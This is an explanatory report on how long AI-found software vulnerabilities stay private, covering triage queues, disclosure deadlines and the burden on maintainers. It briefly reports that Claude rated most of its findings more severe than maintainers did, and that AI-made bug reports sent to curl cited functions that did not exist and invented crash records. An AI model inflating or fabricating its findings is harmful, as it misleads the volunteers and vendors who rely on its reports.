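# How long AI-discovered vulnerabilities stay out of public view: disclosure embargoes, patch cycles and publication incentives

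## What happens between an AI system's discovery and the public announcement

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone do what the program should forbid, such as reading another person's files or taking over the machine. An exploit is a working method, often a small program, that uses the vulnerability to break in. AI systems now find vulnerabilities in large numbers. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had reported 5,087 to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of them (Anthropic, 2026).

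The public learns of these vulnerabilities late, and the delay is mostly deliberate. Publishing a vulnerability before a fix exists reveals it to attackers as well as users. Many finders (the people or companies that discover vulnerabilities) therefore practise coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the vendor (the company that makes the software) or the maintainers (the people who look after an open-source project), then publish later, by an agreed or announced date. The period of secrecy is called the embargo, and the number of days a finder allows between the private report and publication is the disclosure window. CERT/CC, an American centre that has coordinated disclosures for decades, describes the aim as "reducing adversary advantage" while the vulnerability is being fixed.

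### One vulnerability, seven dates

Suppose a few volunteers maintain Larkspur, a fictional free program that other software uses to open picture files. On 1 March, an AI developer uses its newest model to check Larkspur's code, and the model flags a mistake. A picture with an impossible size makes the program write outside its own memory, which could let whoever made the picture take over the computer that opens it.

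When the model flags a vulnerability, the developer has only an unconfirmed claim. Models also flag mistakes that turn out to be harmless or that someone has already reported. The developer therefore has to wait until an engineer has time for triage, which means checking whether the finding is real, how serious it is and whether it is already known. The engineer confirms it on 25 March. On 31 March the developer sends the maintainers a private report with a 90-day disclosure window, which would close on 29 June.

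The maintainers release a repaired version on 15 May, 45 days after the report, and this interval is the fix time. Users aren't protected until they install the release, and the delay before they do is the patch gap. On 20 May the maintainers publish an advisory, a short notice in which they list the vulnerable versions and urge people to update. A CVE record, an entry in the public international catalogue of vulnerabilities, appears the same day with a shared reference number for the flaw. The issuer may have reserved that number weeks earlier, but a reserved entry contains no details and isn't included in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database.

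The developer publishes its full technical analysis on 14 June, 30 days after the fix, under the engineer's name. It does not disclose that a model found the flaw until 1 July, in an article about its research.

| Date | Day | Event | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 0 | The model flags the mistake | Nothing |
| 25 March | 24 | An engineer confirms it | Nothing |
| 31 March | 30 | The developer sends a private report | At most, that a report exists |
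| 15 May | 75 | The maintainers release a fix | That the code has changed |
| 20 May | 80 | The advisory and CVE record appear | Which versions are vulnerable, and how badly |
| 14 June | 105 | The developer publishes full details | How the flaw works |
| 1 July | 122 | The developer credits its model | That an AI found it |

Most of these steps are older than AI. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists six in order: discovery, reporting, validation, remediation, public awareness and deployment. In that sequence, the vendor validates a vulnerability after it is reported. But a developer whose model produces thousands of claims has to check them before reporting them, or maintainers will receive more than they can handle. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, argued in Luta Security's *AI Vulnerability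 Coordination at Vulnapalooza* that finding bugs was never the hardest part. It takes longer to judge what a bug means in context, design a fix and test that the fix breaks nothing else.

### Adding up the publication lag

The publication lag is the number of days from an AI system's discovery to the first public statement that identifies the finding. For Larkspur that statement is the advisory of 20 May, so the lag is 80 days. It splits into three stages:

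publication lag = (discovery to private report) + (private report to fix) + (fix to publication)

80 days = 30 + 45 + 5

Different people control the stages. The AI developer controls the 30 days of validation and queueing, the maintainers control most of the 45 days of repair, and either side can shorten or extend the last 5 days. The 90-day deadline doesn't cover validation and queueing because it starts with the private report. If the Larkspur maintainers never produced a fix, the developer would publish on day 120 (30 + 90). If the finding had sat in the developer's queue for 100 days, the public could have waited 190 days even though the developer met its 90-day deadline.

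CERT/CC notes that phases can occur out of order or recur, for example when each recipient of a report validates it again. In the Larkspur case, that second check would fall inside the 45 days. The last stage is zero if the vendor publishes its advisory together with the fix, and negative if the vulnerability becomes public before the fix. If another researcher independently found the same mistake (a rediscovery) and published it on 20 April, it would become public on day 50, 25 days before the fix, and the sum would be 30 + 45 − 25.

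Finders and maintainers also skip stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers and had an outside security firm check the others first. Some maintainers then shipped a fix but never published an advisory. In those cases, the publication lag ends only if the finder publishes something itself.

A figure for the lag is of little use unless its end point is stated, and the choice of end point is open to some argument. Larkspur's code is open, so anyone could compare the old and new versions on 15 May and work out what the maintainers had repaired. Project Zero (2019), a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in Google's and other companies' software, holds that a public code patch is usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't marked as a security change. AI has strengthened that argument, and Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, treats zero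 days between patch and exploitation as a reasonable, though imperfect, model of how attackers now behave. On that model, attackers learned of the Larkspur flaw on day 75. But an ordinary user, or a researcher counting AI discoveries, could not have identified it before day 80, which is the end point used in the definition above. The technical evidence became available on day 105, and the AI's involvement became public on day 122.

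### Why finders wait, and why for 90 days

People argued over whether to publish security weaknesses before software existed. Duo Security's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with an 1853 treatise in which a locksmith argued that discussing bad locks openly would encourage people to make better ones.

In the early years of computing, people normally kept vulnerabilities quiet. CERT, founded in 1988, collected reports, verified them, alerted the vendors and published once a fix was available. Schneier (2001) explains in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* that vendors had little reason to write a fix when nothing would be published before one existed. Many vulnerabilities stayed open for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who spoke up. Frustrated researchers began posting their findings on public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, sometimes with demonstration exploits. This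 practice, known as full disclosure, prompted vendors to act.

Publishing vulnerabilities also helped attackers. In 2001 Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and listed worms, including Code Red and Nimda, that used flaws after they had been publicly demonstrated. The researcher David Litchfield showed an attack on Microsoft's database server at a conference and, according to Duo Security, later realised that his sample code might have served as a template for the Slammer worm. Defenders of publication replied that the researcher who publishes a vulnerability is often not the first to find it. Attackers had sometimes known about a vulnerability for months or years before the vendor did, and in those cases secrecy protected only the attackers.

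The compromise was to give vendors advance notice while threatening to publish. A policy that circulated on Bugtraq in 2000 gave vendors five working days to reply to a report, and those that didn't reply could expect publication. Schneier wanted researchers to tell the vendor that they would publish in a few weeks, and then to do so. By then CERT had moved to a 45-day limit. Schneier still thought full disclosure had done far more good than harm, and wrote in a later essay, *Debating Full Disclosure*, that advance notice is a good idea "only as long as full disclosure is the threat."

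In 2010, Microsoft adopted the term "coordinated vulnerability disclosure" in place of "responsible disclosure", which had implied that other approaches were irresponsible. Under Microsoft's version, publication coincided with the vendor's update. Google's researchers had let vendors set the date for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months and some never came, according to Project Zero, the team Google set up in 2014. Project Zero gave every vendor a 90-day deadline. People now use "coordinated disclosure" whether or not there is a fixed deadline.

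When Google (2015) extended Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline to the whole company, it called the length "middle-of-the-road", citing existing deadlines of 45 days at CERT, 90 at Yahoo and 120 at ZDI, a programme that buys vulnerabilities from researchers. Project Zero drew attention by enforcing its deadline against the largest companies in the industry. In January 2015 it published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it, and less than two weeks later it published unpatched flaws in Apple's products. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* describes the dispute that followed. The next month, Google relaxed the policy by adding a 14-day grace period for vendors that had a patch scheduled, and invited other researchers to copy the policy word for word.

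By July 2025 Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 vulnerabilities without a fix, though a team inside Google gets more attention from vendors than an unknown researcher does. Ninety days became the norm. In May 2026 Help Net Security's *Anthropic*, a news report on the company's findings, mentioned in passing that new flaws usually stay private for 90 days or until a patch is ready. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps the same 90 days for anything the company reports before 2027. The norm is now getting shorter, and Project Zero is due to cut its deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028.

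### What a developer knows and what it has published

Capability lag is the number of days between a developer first seeing that a model can do something and the public learning that it can. It applies to a model, whereas publication lag applies to a single vulnerability. Suppose the Larkspur flaw was the first serious vulnerability that the developer's model had found. If the developer announced on 10 April that its model finds serious flaws in widely used software, but gave no examples, the capability lag would be 40 days and the publication lag would still be 80. If the developer announced nothing before its article of 1 July, the capability lag would be 122 days. The flaw itself would have been public for the last six weeks of that time, but nobody outside the company would have known that the model had found it.

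In February 2026, Anthropic began using an early snapshot of a model called Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for vulnerabilities. In April, it announced what the model could do and described a few of the flaws. According to Tom's Hardware, fewer than 1% of the potential bugs the model had uncovered were fully patched at that point. That month, the security company VulnCheck searched the CVE catalogue for traces of the work. It found 40 records that credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners, but could explicitly tie only one to Project Glasswing, the programme Anthropic had built around the model. VulnCheck concluded that the attributable impact "remains limited so far", but noted that embargoes covered the rest. Such a count includes only findings that have come out of embargo. By November, Anthropic had counted 230 CVE records for findings by all its models.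 The two counts do not cover quite the same set, but the April figure was plainly a poor guide to what the models had already found.

A flaw can also become public before the AI's involvement does. The CVE record for a flaw in wolfSSL, a widely used encryption library, appeared on 9 April 2026 and credited "Nicholas Carlini from Anthropic" without mentioning a model. Six weeks later, Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had built an exploit for the flaw, one that would let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, and promised to publish the full technical analysis later. Other records do mention the model, such as the Firefox entries in VulnCheck's list, which name the researchers and add "using Claude from Anthropic".

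Whether a public CVE record names the finder depends on who fills it in. The credits field is optional, and the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman told Syed in August 2026 that most issuers leave it empty, partly because people argue over who deserves the credit (Syed, 2026, *Reporter attribution is absent from GitHub's machine-readable vulnerability records*). Syed also traced 43 records that did name a finder into the US government's database and found the names missing from all of them. Anthropic labels its reports to maintainers as AI-found, but those reports are private. The CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, which would let AI companies issue records themselves, calls for human validation, reproducible evidence and, where feasible, a proposed fix, but not for a statement that an AI made the discovery.

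Total CVE counts can provide evidence of AI discovery that individual records do not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the monthly number of high- and critical-severity CVE records rose to more than 3.5 times its previous peak after the April announcement. This strongly suggests that AI systems found many of the newly recorded vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show which ones, which model found them, or when.

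Anyone who uses public results to judge how well AI can attack software therefore needs to allow for both publication delays and undisclosed findings. Larkspur's advisory of 20 May is evidence of what a model could do on 1 March, and the developer may well have been running a better one by 20 May. An outsider counting published AI discoveries in late April would have found none from Larkspur's developer, whether its model was useless or had a hundred findings under embargo. The outsider could have judged which was more likely from an announcement on 10 April, but would have had no example to check it against until 20 May.

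## Checking and queueing before a report is sent

In the Larkspur example, 30 days passed between the model's discovery and the developer's private report. No disclosure deadline limits that stage, and it can last much longer when models find flaws faster than people can check them. Anthropic publishes counts for each step of its process, so outsiders can estimate how long its queue is.

### From candidate to report

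The process starts with a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produces, before triage. Anthropic sends candidates to one of six outside security firms for triage, where researchers first try to reproduce the problem. According to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a detailed report for the maintainers. Anthropic also promises to include a proposed fix where it can, and to try to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch of reports to a single project. The pacing does not apply to flaws that attackers are already using.

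Rating severity takes human effort because the model's own ratings tend to be high. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, a VulnCheck analysis (Garrity, 2026), found that Claude rated 91.5% of findings critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of the same findings. *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (Help Net Security) describes a flaw in Temporal, a system that runs multi-step business processes. Mythos Preview rated the flaw critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Such conditions are hard to judge from source code alone. Anthropic prioritizes critical and high-severity findings, so an inflated rating can move a minor flaw ahead of a serious one.

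### Firefox, where fifty crashes arrived during one check

In early 2026, Anthropic's researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 search the Firefox browser's code for flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model flagged one after twenty minutes. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team filed a report with a proposed fix. Meanwhile, Claude found fifty more distinct inputs that crashed the browser.

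While the team was working through those crashes, a researcher from Mozilla, which makes Firefox, contacted them. Mozilla then encouraged the team to submit everything in bulk without validating each crash. The team scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent 112 reports. The two-week effort produced 22 vulnerabilities, roughly one for every five reports, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. Some of the other reports described bugs that didn't affect security.

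Mozilla, which has its own security engineers, had asked for the raw findings. Its team told Anthropic that the reports were trustworthy because they included a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the problem and a candidate patch.

### What Anthropic has checked and sent

Anthropic's later work on open-source software had the same problem on a far larger scale. The May figures below are from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*, and the November figures are from Anthropic's dashboard.

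| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 (90.8%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported after review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Sent directly to maintainers | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Total reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |

The May column covers Mythos Preview, while the November column also includes other Claude models, so the difference between the columns is larger than what any one model added.

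The 94.2% is a share of the reviewed findings, which are about a sixth of the candidates. Echo, a software supply chain company cited by Help Net Security, warned about the May figure that the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. If Anthropic sent the most promising ones first, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. The confirmed total also includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The team behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, looked at five findings from Mythos Preview and judged one to be a vulnerability, one an ordinary bug and three false. Five findings are too few to overturn a rate based on thousands, but they suggest that maintainers apply a stricter standard than "confirmed as real".

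The table also shows a second queue, between confirmation and reporting. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but only 1,862 had gone to maintainers by that route. That leaves 4,147, up from 1,259 in May. Some of these are duplicates that nobody will report, but Anthropic acknowledges that it and its partners have confirmed many bugs they lack the capacity to report. It estimated that 827 of the bugs waiting in May were of high or critical severity.

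### How long the queue would take to clear

Between the two dates, a period of 164 days, the outside firms reviewed 4,476 findings. That gives a rough clearing time for the candidates that nobody had either reviewed or sent directly:

reviews per day = (6,376 − 1,900) ÷ 164 ≈ 27

candidates waiting = 37,966 − 6,376 − 3,225 = 28,365

time to clear = 28,365 ÷ 27.3 ≈ 1,040 days

That is nearly three years. In June, Garrity had estimated about 2.4 years in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* by a different method, dividing the total number of candidates by the rate at which Anthropic was sending reports.

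The calculation assumes that no finding went through both routes, but this has little effect on the result. If the firms had also reviewed every finding sent directly, 31,590 candidates would be waiting and the result would be about 1,160 days.

It also assumes that no new candidates arrive, but the total grew by 14,947 over the period, or about 91 a day, more than three times the rate of review. Garrity's count around the start of September was 26,153, so the total rose by about 3,100 in the first three months and by nearly 12,000 in the next two. Anthropic was already including other Claude models by September, so the wider coverage can't easily explain the faster growth after that.

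Direct reporting moves findings out of the queue faster. Anthropic's total for that route rose by 2,096 over the period, or about 13 a day. The two routes together removed about 40 findings a day, but the queue still grew from 19,990 in May to 28,365 in November. At that pace, clearing it would take about 710 days even if no new candidates arrived, and it will never clear if they keep arriving at the average rate.

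These figures don't give the expected wait for a serious flaw, because Anthropic looks at the worst candidates first. A critical one may reach a reviewer quickly, while a minor one may never be reviewed. Anthropic could also shorten the wait by hiring more firms or finding a way to discard weak candidates in bulk. After review, findings still have to wait to be reported. Anthropic and its partners reported 1,395 reviewed findings in those 164 days, about 8.5 a day. At that rate, reporting the 4,147 confirmed findings would take another 490 days, if all of them deserved a report.

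While findings wait to be checked and reported, other people find and fix the same flaws. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and expects the problem to get worse as findings age. An outsider who sees such a fix has no reason to connect it with Claude, even if Claude found the flaw first.

### What maintainers receive

Anthropic says that several maintainers have asked it to slow down because they need more time to design patches. Maintainers also receive reports from others. According to Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026), the number of vulnerabilities reported on GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, quadrupled between January and March 2026 compared with the previous 90 days. No single reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume, so one company sending fewer reports would have reduced the total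 only slightly, though it could still help a small project a lot.

In 2025 Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, described the project as overwhelmed by reports that AI had made up. Some cited functions that did not exist or included invented records of crashes. Curl stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) recounts that by April Stenberg was saying the junk reports had stopped and curl was getting more and more "really good security reports", almost all of them made with AI.

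Good reports are a burden too. In the October talk *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said that each issue takes hours to days of work and that better reports take longer to assess. Once the team has confirmed a flaw, the fix is usually quick. Duplicates are common because several people run the same tools on the same code. Reports are often right about a bug but wrong about whether it matters for security. Stenberg also quoted an estimate from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a 1.8-million-line application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Having engineers triage them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan.

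Not every project has seen curl's improvement. Directus, an open-source data platform, still found only about 5% of its submissions genuine, the same share curl had estimated a year earlier. William Woodruff, whom Filippo Valsorda quotes in a newsletter, triages well over a dozen reports a week and finds that many are real but of unclear importance to a typical user. He now leans away from coordinated disclosure for that reason.

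Jeremy Stanley, who coordinates vulnerability reports for several large projects, wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (April 2026) that their processes were "bursting at the seams". One option was to make reports public on receipt, so that the wider community could help check them instead of leaving the work to the few overworked people with access to private reports. Some colleagues preferred to keep the existing process, and Stanley settled for telling people to avoid embargoes unless they were necessary. A project that did publish on receipt would eliminate its part of the publication lag, but it would also reveal the vulnerabilities to attackers.

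The same people also have to read ordinary code contributions. Zorz describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Those running projects with more than 50 contributors estimated that close to a third of incoming code changes were low quality or AI-generated, and they ranked burnout as their main worry about AI-assisted work.

GitHub has had trouble keeping up too. It published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, more than five times its usual monthly total, but that still wasn't enough, according to its *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records*. In October the company limited private vulnerability reports. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *GitHub Slams the Brakes on Private Vulnerability Reports*, took this as an admission that a process dependent on human maintainers doesn't scale. Eight weeks later Evans (2026), in *Private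 vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub*, wrote that more projects were opening a private channel and researchers were using it at record scale.

### Whether to send findings unchecked

By November, Anthropic had sent 63% of its reported findings straight to maintainers, and it warns that these may include false positives. This seems to conflict with its disclosure policy, where the company says a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed every finding it reports.

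There is a decent case for sending reports directly to maintainers without having an outside firm check them first. Maintainers know their own code, so they can often tell whether an attacker could reach the faulty part, whether somebody has already reported the problem, and whether it falls outside what the software is meant to protect against. An outside firm has to work this out from scratch and may get it wrong. A direct report also starts the countdown to public disclosure.

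The argument against direct reporting is that it moves the work of checking from a well-funded company to people who are often volunteers. A maintainer of ImageMagick, an image-processing program, said that reading and understanding one security report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, maintainers would need about 1,600 to 3,200 hours to read Anthropic's 3,225 direct reports, not counting the time to fix anything. If the direct reports were as accurate as the reviewed ones, about 190 would be false, but they could easily be less accurate.

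Duplicate reports add to the waste. Between October and November, Anthropic lowered its totals for direct reports and for all reports, mainly because many of the reported findings duplicated its other findings. The count of findings reported after outside review did not fall. A developer can check for duplicates before it sends anything, and doing so doesn't require knowing the code as well as a maintainer does.

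It matters a great deal whether the maintainers asked for the findings. In May, Anthropic said it sometimes reported findings directly when maintainers asked it to. By November, it listed such requests as only one of the circumstances in which it reports directly, and its dashboard does not separate requested findings from the rest.

*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub did more of the work before sending reports. The companies reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. According to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, a Microsoft model scanned the code, GitHub's security team removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers confirmed each problem by hand and worked out a fix. The manual checks took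 about two days per project on average. By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99. That is encouraging, but all six projects had already received security funding from GitHub, and the attention possible in a small pilot would be hard to give to 37,966 candidates.

Sending a finding unchecked shortens the publication lag only if the maintainers get to it sooner than a reviewer would have. Mozilla's maintainers probably did, but a volunteer with a dozen other reports to read that week may take longer, and the disclosure window runs in the meantime.

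## Disclosure deadlines set by finders, coordinators and governments

A disclosure window normally opens when the finder sends its private report, even if the recipient has no time to read it. Some finders publish on a set day whether or not a fix exists, while others wait for the vendor's permission. In November 2026, Project Zero and Anthropic announced shorter deadlines within three days of each other, and both gave AI as the reason.

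### What starts the clock

According to its guidance for vendors, CERT/CC counts its disclosure deadline from its first attempt to contact them, so they can't delay publication by ignoring its emails. Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* allows earlier publication if a vendor doesn't respond. The programme tries again after five business days, may turn to an intermediary after five more, and may publish 15 business days after its first contact attempt if it still can't reach anyone. A vendor that responds gets 120 days, which is about 14 weeks longer.

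About twenty Linux distributors, such as Debian and Red Hat, receive advance notice of flaws through a private mailing list so that they can prepare updates. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum embargo of 14 days for the list and asks for fewer than 7. It encourages reporters to contact the software's developers first, and it requires those reporting flaws in the kernel, the core of Linux, to wait for the fix before they write to the list. The 14 days therefore often start after most of the time needed for a fix has passed.

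OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that its models and staff find in other people's software, does not commit the company to "strict publication timelines". OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's or maintainer's explicit consent. It reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations, for instance if the vendor is unreachable or hasn't acted diligently, and OpenAI decides when those conditions hold.

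### What a fix changes

CERT/CC publishes after 45 days, with or without a fix. Under Project Zero's rule from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor had 90 days to release a fix. If there was no fix by day 90, Project Zero published that day. If the vendor met the deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the fix, so that users had time to install it. Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives the example of a flaw fixed on day 47, which would become public on day 77.

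Anthropic aims to share details publicly when the window closes or when a patch comes out, whichever is first. It also says it generally waits a further period after the patch before publishing "full technical details". In June, Garrity called these statements contradictory. They are compatible if Anthropic first names the vulnerable software and only later explains how an attack works, but Anthropic doesn't say so explicitly. It also doesn't say how much it would reveal about a flaw that is still unpatched when the window closes.

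On the distributors' list, a flaw generally counts as public once its fix is in a public code repository, even if nobody has announced it. The person who reported the flaw must then post enough detail for others to fix it, but can hold back a working exploit. Openwall encourages them to post the exploit within 30 days.

### Exceptions

Most of these deadlines are shorter when there is evidence that attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy no longer keeps it from them. Project Zero and Anthropic both allow 7 days in such cases, and Anthropic allows 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix and asks for time. CERT/CC may publish early, and OpenAI may publish without consent.

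Some disclosure deadlines are extended because the fix is slow for technical reasons. CERT/CC extends its schedule when a fix requires changes to standards or to core parts of an operating system. Anthropic agrees on a separate timeline with the vendor when the software is hard to update, as in critical infrastructure, or when the fix requires a new version of a technical specification. Silvanovich notes that Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware, including for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design.

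Project Zero will publish before its ordinary disclosure deadline if a vendor asks, but it no longer extends that deadline on request. It has abolished the 14-day grace period for vendors with a fix on the way.

These were the rules in early December 2026:

| Whose rule | Window | After a fix | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days from the report | No change to the date | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; earlier if the vendor asks or others have published; rare extensions for hardware |
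| Anthropic | 90 days from the report | Full details 45 days later | 7 days if attackers are using the flaw; 14 extra days if a fix is in progress |
| OpenAI | None | No set date | May publish without consent, for example if the vendor does not act |
| CERT/CC | 45 days from first contact attempt | No change to the date | Earlier if attackers are using the flaw; later for changes to standards |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | No set wait | 15 business days if the vendor can't be reached; 30 to 90 days if an earlier fix was faulty; rare extensions |
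| Linux distributors' list | 14 days from the message to the list | Usually counts as public once the fix is in a public repository | Exploit code may follow later |

Projects that receive reports can also set disclosure deadlines, which may be shorter than the finder's. GNOME (2026), the project behind a widely used Linux desktop, reduced its deadline from 90 days to 30, effective 1 August 2026. The developer who announced the change said that outside contributors sometimes attempt a fix once a flaw has a CVE number, so 90 days of confidentiality only delayed their help. The developer added that the shorter deadline would probably suit GNOME better even without the rise in AI-generated reports.

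The Linux kernel usually keeps a flaw private for at most 7 days, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). Flaws found with AI don't get those 7 days. *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the fix and a description that leaves out how to exploit the flaw go straight to the public mailing lists, while the full report and the code that triggers the flaw go privately to the maintainers.

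OpenAI's policy is generally to follow the recipient's procedure, and it sets no deadline of its own. A kernel flaw that one of its models found would therefore become public as soon as somebody posted a fix.

### Project Zero's fixed publication date

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced its "90+30" policy with one it calls "Full 90". It now publishes every flaw 90 days after reporting it to the vendor, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. The deadline falls to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

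Project Zero fixed the date partly because of its workload. It now finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, and under the old rule it often had to exchange several messages with a vendor to agree on whether a flaw was fixed. This is getting harder to decide as vendors try other remedies, such as temporarily switching off the vulnerable part of a program. Project Zero will still track fixes and tell vendors when one doesn't work, but whether a flaw is fixed will no longer affect the publication date.

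Although the change brings some publications forward, it can delay publication of flaws fixed before day 60. Under the old rule, Project Zero published a flaw 30 days after its fix, so these flaws would have become public before day 90. In one of Project Zero's examples, a flaw fixed on day 47 would now appear on day 90 instead of day 77 unless the vendor asked for earlier publication. When the window falls to 60 days, the same flaw will appear 17 days sooner than under the old rule. In another example, the vendor releases a fix on day 83. Publication on day 60 would come 23 days before that fix, and publication on day 30 would come 53 days before it.

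### Anthropic's two deadlines

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) followed three days later. For reports it sends from 1 January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for all others. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a fix instead of 45. Reports already open on 1 January keep their old deadlines, so maintainers will have until 31 March if Anthropic reports a serious flaw on 31 December, but only until 31 January if it sends the same report a day later.

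Anthropic will also turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days without an answer to its first report, instead of 30. For a serious flaw, the coordinator then has 15 days, down from 60, to reach the maintainers and get a fix before Anthropic's deadline. If the coordinator were CERT/CC, its 45-day window would run until at least day 60 after Anthropic's report, a month past that deadline.

The new deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models scan open-source code and send the results directly to maintainers. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, points out that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings follow. Anthropic sends most of its findings to maintainers without an outside firm's review. If it counts these as unreviewed,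 the new deadlines may cover only a minority of its reports.

### The longest delay under each rule

For a fixed flaw, the longest wait for full details occurs when the vendor releases its fix on the last permitted day and the finder then waits the full period afterwards:

longest wait = disclosure window + any extension + wait after the fix

The maximum under Anthropic's old rule is therefore 90 + 14 + 45 = 149 days. Project Zero's grace period did not add to its maximum, because the team published on day 120 whether the fix came on day 90 or day 104. All figures in the table are days from the private report, and those in brackets include Anthropic's 14-day extension.

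| Rule | Flaw without a fix | Full details of a fixed flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2021 to 12 November 2026 | 90 | 120 |
| Project Zero, since 13 November 2026 | 90 | 90 |
| Project Zero, from 2 February 2027 | 60 | 60 |
| Project Zero, from 3 January 2028 | 30 | 30 |
| Anthropic, reports sent before 2027 | 90 (104) | 135 (149) |
| Anthropic from 2027, high and critical | 30 (44) | 60 (74) |
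| Anthropic from 2027, all others | 45 (59) | 75 (89) |

The table leaves out special cases. For example, Anthropic sets no maximum for a flaw in a technical specification. No figure can be calculated for OpenAI. CERT/CC's 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative's 120 days are their ordinary limits, but both organizations sometimes allow more time.

The new rules cut the longest wait for full details by up to 90 days at Project Zero and 75 days at Anthropic. The public often learns of a flaw from the vendor's own advisory before the full details are published.

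### Whether shorter deadlines protect users

Project Zero and Anthropic argue that a flaw is now less likely to stay secret for 90 days. If one model can find it, another probably can too, and Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve. The kernel's security team makes the strongest claim, that AI-found bugs "systematically surface simultaneously across multiple researchers, often on the same day." On that view, an embargo mainly keeps the flaw from people who could help fix it.

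The strength of this argument depends on the rate of rediscovery. If attackers have a 1% chance each day of finding a particular flaw, they have a 74% chance of missing it for 30 days (0.99^30) but only a 40% chance of missing it for 90 (0.99^90). If the daily chance is 0.1%, they have a 91% chance of missing it for 90 days, and there is much less reason to hurry. Both rates are hypothetical, and the real one surely varies a great deal between flaws.

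Faster exploitation weakens the case for waiting to publish a flaw's details after it is fixed. Silvanovich, who assumes that attackers can exploit a flaw as soon as its patch appears, considers Project Zero's 30-day wait pointless, and even harmful because it gives people a "false sense of secrecy." Anthropic has shortened its wait but still thinks users benefit from having 30 days to install a fix before attack instructions are public. The wait seems reasonable as protection against attackers who can't easily reconstruct the flaw themselves, but there will be fewer of them as models improve.

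None of this shows that publishing an *unfixed* flaw helps anyone. Vendors told Project Zero that an immediate change could expose users while companies were still improving their repair processes, and Silvanovich accepts that embargoes have some short-term benefit. Project Zero is therefore shortening its window in stages. Vendors also worried that a tight deadline would lead companies to fix Project Zero's reports before more serious flaws reported by others, and that companies unable to meet the deadline might stop trying.

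The effect of a shorter deadline depends largely on whether it leads to a faster fix. The maintainers of Larkspur, the fictional picture program, received their report on 31 March and released a fix 45 days later. If they could not have worked any faster, a 30-day deadline would have made the flaw public on 30 April and given attackers 15 days to use it before a fix existed. If the deadline had led them to finish by 30 April, users would have had a fix 15 days sooner, which matters if an attacker had already found the flaw.

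Large vendors seem to respond to deadlines. As of July 2025, Project Zero had published fewer than 5% of its findings before a fix was available, though it gave vendors 90 days. There is less reason to expect the same of volunteers. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities it had reported, though it argues that models can now help write them.

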